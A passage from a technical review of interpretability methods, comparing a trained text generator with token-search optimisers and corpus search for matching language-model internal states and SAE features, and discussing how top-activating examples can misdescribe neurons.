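A MAEM writes each text from scratch, so it isn't limited to changing one token at a time. Like ADAPT's beam searches, it chooses each token using the ones before it, so it can write "New York" without passing through "New car". Two samples for the same direction can differ at every token.

Best-of-k sampling draws k texts, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is like restarting a search k times, except that each attempt takes about 0.05 seconds of GPU time.

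The training can still get stuck. Suppose the MAEM writes "red car" 99% of the time and "New York" 1% of the time, and the reward is the activation, which is 4 for "red car" and 9 for "New York". Only about 8% of groups of eight texts include "New York". When one does, the group's average is about 4.6, so "New York" scores far above average and becomes more likely. In the other 92% of groups, all eight texts score 4, so there is no difference to learn from. De Schamphelaere and colleagues discard such groups. If the MAEM wrote "New York" only once in a million texts, about one group in 125,000 would contain it.

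Training can only reinforce what the model already writes occasionally. But unlike a separate search for each neuron, the model uses the same weights for all directions, so a phrase it learns to use for one direction may help with another. The training depended on this sharing, because it drew about 614,000 times from a pool of 941,000 directions and so can't have covered them all.

The reward also does not encourage varied texts. If a neuron responded equally to "New York" and "old boat", a MAEM that always wrote "New York" would get the full reward.

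### The comparison on 486 internal states

The main test used 486 internal states from web documents outside the training data. Each original document matches its own state perfectly, so a score of 1 is possible, at least for a text of that length. All scores below are computed after subtracting the model's average state.

| Method | Targets | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy of Qwen, best of 8 | 486 | 0.191 |
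| GCG, one run | 64 | 0.390 |
| EPO, one run | 64 | 0.396 |
| Corpus search, 10 million tokens | 486 | 0.572 |
| MAEM, one sample | 486 | 0.759 |
| MAEM, best of 8 | 486 | 0.822 |
| MAEM, best of 64 | 486 | 0.850 |

On the 64 targets that GCG and EPO attempted, the MAEM averaged 0.746 with one sample and 0.812 with the best of eight. Its average sample beat the best corpus passage on 92% of the 486 targets. This ability comes from the training, because the untrained copy received the same injected direction and did hardly better than the 0.175 scored by text written with no information about the target.

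The MAEM's texts were also fluent. A language model from a different family assigned slightly higher probability to them than to the passages the states came from.

The researchers recorded one target state at the word "contained", in an article's sentence about breast milk from different mothers. The MAEM's best text was about how "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria" and scored 0.88. EPO's best text included "a transition zone containing both Tropical species" and scored 0.32. For another target, recorded at the word "Additionally", EPO also found the right word but surrounded it with fragments about something else. In both cases, the token search seems to have found the right word, then stalled before it built the context.

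Although the MAEM was trained only on English text, it beat a search of the source's own corpus on 12 of 21 sources in other languages, programming languages and mathematics, and lost on seven. But a language classifier classified only 36% of its best texts for Greek targets as Greek, compared with 84% of the best corpus passages. Unless the classifier was wrong, text in the wrong language can match an internal state quite well.

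The MAEM took 3.35 seconds of GPU time per target to generate 64 samples. GCG took 274.5 seconds (82 times as long) and EPO took 932 seconds (280 times as long). This comparison leaves out the time spent scoring the samples and, more importantly, training the MAEM. For every 1,000 GPU-hours of training, a researcher would have to study about 13,000 targets before the MAEM saved time over GCG, or about 3,900 before it saved time over EPO.

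### Whether GCG and EPO had a fair chance

Each search tested a reasonable number of candidates, about 76,500 texts per target, almost exactly as many as Thompson and colleagues used for EPO. But these texts had 32 tokens instead of 12, so the same number of candidates had to cover nearly three times as many positions.

EPO's fluency weights were a more serious handicap. It ran with three texts instead of eight, at weights of 0.1, 0.19 and 0.37. Thompson and colleagues had designed their settings for activations on about the same scale as cross-entropy, and they warned that other targets would need different ones. The target here was a cosine, which can't exceed 1. Even at the lowest weight, reducing cross-entropy from 13.2, for gibberish, to EPO's average of 4.9 improved the objective as much as raising the cosine by 0.83. The objective therefore strongly favoured fluent text at the expense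 of the target.

GCG had no fluency weight, so a fluency weight can't explain its low score. However, GCG did maximise the raw cosine, while the test used the adjusted one. The MAEM was also trained with the raw cosine as its reward, but in the test it received each target with the average already removed.

Each search had only one random start per target, whereas Cardoso and colleagues had given GCG six. We can estimate how much extra starts would have helped GCG. The standard error of its average implies a standard deviation of about 0.17 across the 64 targets. Even if all of that variation were luck and the scores followed a bell curve, the best of eight runs would average about 0.64. That is still well below the score of a single MAEM sample, and the eight runs would take about 37 minutes of GPU time per target.

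A better starting text might have helped more. The best corpus passages averaged about 0.56 on these 64 targets, so both searches would have started much higher from those passages. Starting GCG from the MAEM's own text would show whether changing single tokens can still improve it.

The targets favoured the MAEM because they were states from fluent English web text, the kind of text it had trained on. Matching a whole state also leaves less room for strange solutions than maximising a single feature or neuron, where GCG may find strongly activating inputs that no language model would write. De Schamphelaere and colleagues mention that GCG was ahead in an earlier test on SAE features, which used a different version of the MAEM. They don't consider that test comparable with their final results, and they did not run GCG on the features in the next test. Their evidence against token search is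 therefore strong for whole internal states but weak for single features.

### How strongly the texts activate SAE features

The researchers gave the MAEM the reading directions of 512 SAE features that it had not trained on, drawn equally from each quarter of the range from rare to common. A higher cosine usually means a higher activation, because v · h equals the cosine multiplied by the lengths of v and h. But the activation also depends on the length of h, which the reward did not include. The table shows how often the best of the samples reached each level. The corpus peak is the feature's highest activation in 10 million tokens of real text.

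| | One sample | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activates the feature | 83% | 89% | 94% |
| Reaches half the corpus peak | 69% | 78% | 81% |
| Exceeds the corpus peak | 14% | 31% | 46% |

Plain EPO beat the top dataset example on 95% of the Gemma features in *ContextBench*. The figures are only loosely comparable, because *ContextBench* used a different model, SAEs and corpus, and its searches maximised the activation directly. Still, they don't suggest that the MAEM is the stronger optimiser for SAE features.

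Of the 512 features, 33 (6.5%) remained inactive even after 64 samples. If every sample had an independent 83% chance of activating any feature, three samples would activate more than 99% of them. The MAEM must be repeating the same mistake on those 33 features.

### The features it never activates

Most of the failures were on rare features. The best of eight samples activated 62% of the features in the rarest quarter and at least 97% in each of the other quarters.

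The failure rate also depended on the kind of feature. In a larger test of about 2,000 features, the MAEM failed with all eight samples on 1.6% of features for a topic and 4.5% of features for a word. It failed on 25% of features for lists and tables, 34% for text that repeats something earlier, and 38% for fixed templates.

Text that activates the features the MAEM missed does exist, as those features fired a median of 2,760 times in a corpus of 61 million tokens. With eight attempts per feature, a language model that saw 16 corpus passages for each feature, but not its direction, activated 95% of features, compared with 89% for the MAEM on the same set. With one attempt, both activated 83%. The model that saw the passages did better with eight attempts because its later attempts were different enough to activate features that its first had missed.

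When the MAEM missed a feature, it usually wrote coherent text about something related. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone doesn't give the MAEM enough information about the structure in which the feature fires. Further training on corpus passages for the missed features made the overall results worse. In the larger test, it fixed 26 features and broke 304 that had worked.

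A token search might do better on some of these features. It also starts with only the direction, but it measures the activation after every change, while the MAEM writes its whole text without feedback.

### Eight samples, about two different texts

The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set contains. Eight identical texts score 1 and eight completely unrelated ones score 8. The MAEM's eight samples for a feature had a median score of 2.2, compared with 2.9 for the top eight corpus passages and 3.4 for texts from the language model that had seen corpus passages.

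The researchers attribute the lack of variety to the reward, which doesn't encourage it. The "New York" and "old boat" example would lead us to expect this. *MAEMM*, the code for an earlier version of the training, includes a bonus for texts that activate the same direction in different ways. The bonus raised diversity by about 11% and lowered the cosine by about 2%. It had to exclude degenerate text, because without that exclusion the model could earn the bonus by writing gibberish, and the training collapsed.

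### Stronger texts, worse descriptions

The last test was whether the texts help to describe a feature. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read 16 texts that activate the feature and wrote a description. The same model then read 40 new corpus passages, half of which activated the feature, and used only the description to judge which ones did.

| Source of the 16 texts | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected | Average |
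|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest corpus passages | 71% | 91% | 81% |
| Strongest of 64 MAEM samples | 38% | 99% | 68% |
| Most varied of 64 MAEM samples | 40% | 98% | 69% |
| None (another feature's description) | 7% | 94% | 50% |

The descriptions based on the MAEM's texts were too narrow. For example, one feature responds to reports of scientific findings. The MAEM's best text for it had an activation of 17.0, above the corpus maximum of 15.7, but nearly all of its strongest texts were about an analysis that had identified "numerous" or "dozens of" known compounds. The resulting description covered little else and scored 62%, while the description based on corpus passages mentioned discovery in general and scored 88%. The researchers chose this feature from those where corpus passages led to clearly better descriptions. They also show a feature for the word "perpetuate" where the MAEM's texts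 led to the better description.

The lack of variety in the MAEM's texts seems to matter more than their strength. The corpus passages in this test were also the strongest available, so both descriptions came from extreme examples. The MAEM's descriptions also missed more passages than the corpus-based ones at every level of activation, accepting 27 percentage points fewer of the weakest active passages and 29 points fewer of the strongest. If strength were the whole problem, the loss should have been much smaller among the strongest passages. Choosing the most varied of the 64 samples barely helped, but that may be because all 64 showed the same aspect of the feature.

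Using only the most strongly activating text seems to be a separate problem from lack of variety. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared ways of choosing real passages for the same kind of description. Passages from across the range of activations led to significantly better descriptions than the most strongly activating passages alone. A MAEM with more varied output would probably still have this weakness, since its reward favours the most strongly activating text it can write.

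The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The describing model had nearly twice as much text to read when given corpus passages, about 1,020 tokens per feature compared with 545. The test passages also came from a corpus, which favours descriptions based on corpus text. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the feature ordinarily does, but the test does not reward descriptions of unusual text that also activates the feature.

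The MAEM did much better when the task was to recognise what a direction stands for. The researchers built steering vectors for 334 known concepts and asked another language model, the judge, to pick the right concept out of ten after reading eight texts. The judge succeeded for 96% of the concepts with the MAEM's texts and 61% with the top corpus passages. It only has to tell one concept from nine others, so eight versions of the same clear example can be enough. However, a strongly activating text can still mislead the judge. For the concept of structured lists, all 64 of the MAEM's texts were lists, but the items were about politics, and the judge chose a concept that matched their content.

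## When a neuron's strongest inputs mislead: the BERT illusion study

Even a search that always found the global optimum would show only the most extreme text a neuron responds to. Top dataset examples have the same limitation, and Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading it can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For each neuron, they read the sentences that activated it most in different corpora, and the neuron often seemed to respond to something different in each corpus.

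### One neuron, three subjects

The study's main example is neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, it responded most strongly to those asking what a song means. Its top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Its top sentences from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each corpus alone suggests a clear description of the neuron, but the other two contradict it.

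The four corpora, including a second sample of Wikipedia, had 624,712 sentences in total. BERT puts a special marker at the start of each sentence, and the researchers used BERT's final state at that marker, a list of 768 numbers, as a summary of the sentence. A "neuron" in this study is one of those 768 numbers. The researchers also tested random directions, scoring each sentence by the dot product of its state with the direction.

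Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether it contained top examples or a random draw. A pattern could be a shared subject, phrase or structure, and had to appear in at least three of the ten.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
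| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The top examples did share patterns, but these changed from corpus to corpus, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. That average probably comes from only a handful of neurons. The paper reports 25 neurons, but its breakdown by corpus adds up to 25 sets of sentences, and the researchers could compare a neuron's patterns across corpora only if it appeared in several sets.

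A larger test, which needed no annotators, gave a similar result. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided a corpus into fifths by activation and checked whether any of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. In a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the neuron–token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora, so more than nine in ten of the trends in any one corpus were missing from at least one other. Noise may have hidden some of them, since the rarest tokens appeared only about 20 times per fifth.

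This test used the whole range of activations, not just the top ten sentences, so reading weaker examples from the same corpus would not have fully solved the problem.

### Why the subject changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from BERT's representation of the sentence, so the top examples in different corpora come from different regions of BERT's representation space.

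This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The researchers attribute them to BERT placing similar sentences close together in its embedding space. If one question about a song activates a neuron strongly, similar questions probably do too, and they fill the top ten. The neuron need not track songs elsewhere in the space, since songs may just be the cluster that lies furthest in its direction.

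To test this, they compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours. The two sets of similarities overlapped more for directions where annotators had found a pattern, with an average score of 0.026, against 0.010 for the others. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a perfect overlap would score 1, so the result only modestly supports clusters as the main cause.

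The third cause is people's readiness to see patterns. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether a few unusual sentences caused the illusion. In the Quora corpus, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of sentences furthest from all the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these sentences, and even when they removed the most distant 10%. Outliers still matter when using an optimiser, because it can compose text more unusual than anything on Quora. Such text may activate a neuron strongly because it is unusual in general, and so reveal little about that neuron.

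### Better searching would not have helped

The researchers scored every sentence in each corpus, so they had its true maximum. These results therefore did not come from a search getting stuck, and restarts or annealing would not have changed them.

The BERT illusion study searched too small a space. It compared the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in each of two corpora. In 62% of cases, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than all ten from the other. The corpus with the lower activations didn't contain the neuron's strongest triggers, which an unrestricted search could have found.

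Where the ranges overlap but the subjects differ, the neuron responds about equally to several things, so it is a mistake to describe it by only one of them. This mistake would be harder to notice with an unrestricted search, because there would be no second corpus to compare the result with.

### A neuron for chess and recipes

A hypothetical neuron with two triggers illustrates the difference between a search failing to find the maximum and the limits of what we can learn from the maximum itself. In a corpus of a million passages, 100 contain chess problems and activate the neuron at 10. Another 10,000 are recipes and activate it at 5. The rest don't activate it. Turning a recipe into a chess problem means changing many words, and no single change to a recipe raises the activation.

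| Method | What it finds | Share of activating passages on that subject |
|---|---|---|
| Global search | Chess, at 10 | 1% |
| Top ten passages | Chess, at 10 | 1% |
| Local search from a random activating passage | A recipe, at 5, in 99% of runs | 99% |
| Random sample of 20 activating passages | Recipes, plus chess in 18% of samples | 99% to 100% |
| Ten passages near 5 and ten near 10 | Both | 100% |

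The global search finds the highest possible activation, which occurs on chess text, but chess makes up only 1% of the passages that activate the neuron. The local search usually stops at recipes, which reach half that activation and make up the other 99%. If the neuron's effect on the rest of the model is proportional to its activation, recipes also account for 98% of that effect (10,000 × 5, compared with 100 × 10 for chess).

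Parallel tempering or larger edits might let the search move from a recipe to a chess problem. The search would then be better at maximising activation, but its results would be a less reliable guide to the neuron's ordinary behaviour.

The recipe is typical only because the search started from an activating passage, and most activating passages are recipes. If chess problems were common and recipes rare, the global optimum would be the typical text. A search from random text could end at either, depending on which was easier to reach by changing one word at a time. Stopping early therefore does not ensure a typical result, but it helps to start from text that ordinarily activates the neuron, as Foote's method does.

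### Snow at the top, dogs below

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports a real case of misleading top inputs in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The images that most activate its neuron 136 show snow, skiing and snowmobiles, but at lower activations the neuron responds to dogs. Descriptions based only on the top images cover the snow and miss the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng treat these as two distinct roles, though they may be connected through sled dogs.

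They also measured how much the strongest inputs matter. They set each neuron's activation to zero, one neuron at a time, and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most:

| Images included | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
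| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 100 had nearly eight times the average effect, but there were so few of these images that they contributed very little to the total. A researcher would learn even less about the total from a single optimised input. This result comes from an image model, though, and strong activations may account for more of a neuron's effect in language models.

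### Sampling weaker activations

The simplest remedy is to read passages from several levels of activation. As the previous section described, this produced better descriptions of SAE features than top examples alone. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also reports that the benefit of showing more examples soon levels off, so adding a few recipes would help more than adding thirty more chess problems.

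The sampling method also affects which kinds of passage the researcher sees. A random sample of 20 would miss the chess problems 82% of the time. Sampling five passages from each quarter of the ranking would miss them about as often, because even the top quarter is 96% recipes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter, which would show about ten chess problems and twenty recipes. Sampling evenly across activation levels, as in the last row of the chess table, also shows both, but it makes chess look as common as recipes, so a researcher should record how many passages fall at each level.

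Other methods organise the examples by subject. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups a neuron's activating passages and describes each group separately. But it starts from the passages with the highest activations, which for the invented neuron would all be about chess. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) assigns each concept a range of activations around its average, so chess would get a range near 10 and recipes one near 5. This requires text already labelled by concept, so the method would find the recipe range only if someone had thought to label recipes.

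Weak activations are also harder to describe. L10.N5, the neuron for "example", responded to many unrelated things below an activation of 5. Oikarinen and Weng tried to cover the full range of activations by describing each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "ski" and "dog". For ResNet-50, their predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on new images, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.38 still accounts for only about 14% of the variation.

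Sampling cannot reveal a trigger that is missing from the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing an interpretation on several corpora, which helps even when the researcher reads only the top examples. If the corpus had contained no chess problems, recipes would have appeared in the top ten. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) takes the ten strongest sentences from each of four corpora, though one of its comparisons must exclude every SAE feature that is inactive in at least one corpus.

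### Searching for several different texts

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) warn in *Feature Visualization* that an optimised image may show only one "facet" of what a neuron responds to, while dataset examples show what it responds to at every level of activation. One of their remedies is to optimise several images together and penalise them for being alike.

For two texts, this could mean maximising

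f(t₁) + f(t₂) − w · s(t₁, t₂)

where s is the similarity of the texts and w is the weight of the penalty. Suppose s is 1 for two texts on the same subject and 0 otherwise. Two chess problems then score 20 − w, while a chess problem and a recipe score 15. The search includes the recipe only if w is above 5.

If w is above 10, the search can return irrelevant text. For a neuron that responds only to chess, a chess problem paired with any unrelated text scores 10, which is now higher than the score for two chess problems. The researcher might take the unrelated text for a second trigger, though checking its activation would reveal the mistake. In general, a second trigger with activation a, which the researcher doesn't know beforehand, appears only if w is above 10 − a. Finding weak triggers therefore requires a w close to 10, the level above which irrelevant text can appear.

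Similarity is also hard to measure. Two chess problems surrounded by different filler may count as different texts, and the search would then avoid the penalty without finding the recipes. For images, Olah and colleagues compare which of the network's channels respond together. A text search could compare the model's internal states instead, but the filler affects those states too.

They also suggest starting from varied dataset examples. For the invented neuron, a local search from a recipe and another from a chess problem would end at the two optima, with no penalty to tune. The researcher would still need the corpus to find out how often each trigger occurs.

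### Neurons with one main job

The choice between the global optimum and a local one would matter much less if most neurons had only one trigger, and evidence from late 2026 suggests that many come close to this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's range) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

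Cammarata calls the work an informal essay and warns that the figures depend on how far down the range one looks and on what counts as one function. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A description based on its strongest input would be too narrow but would get the general subject right, which is a milder error than describing the recipe neuron as a chess neuron.

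Tigges and colleagues grouped a neuron's activations by the other neurons that drive it and the ones that use its output. Most neurons in the model they studied had a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception is a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Whether a search returned text about Colorado or tornadoes would depend on which activates the neuron more strongly, not on which is more common.

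They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports studying strong activations, but that range is far broader than the one targeted by a search for the maximum. In a corpus of 10 million tokens, 300,000 lie above the 97th percentile, and the top ten are a tiny fraction of them. The finding also comes from only one model.

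In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap instead measured what a neuron contributes to the model's output. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's internal state. They interpreted these vectors with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Because this finding is about outputs, it is compatible with unrelated inputs activating the same neuron.

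One neuron in a Llama model contributes "John" when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is about the unrelated question of who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this when its activation is negative, so a search for the highest activation would probably find neither trigger. The search would have to minimise the activation instead, and if it returned only text about passwords, it would suggest a neuron for computer security. The researcher would have to read the output vector to see what the two triggers share.

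These findings contradict the BERT study less directly than they seem to. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the numbers in BERT's final summary of a sentence, whereas the 2026 studies looked at units inside a layer, each of which adds its own vector to the model's state. In BERT, patterns were as common for random directions as for neurons, which suggests the 768 numbers in the summary were not especially meaningful units. The warning probably applies most to searches that target arbitrary directions, and less to those that target the neurons Cammarata describes.

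Rare triggers can also be important. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the Goodfire work, points out that interpretability was partly meant to anticipate how models behave in unexpected situations. A researcher with that aim may care more about the chess problems than the recipes, and a search can find such problems even if the corpus contains none.
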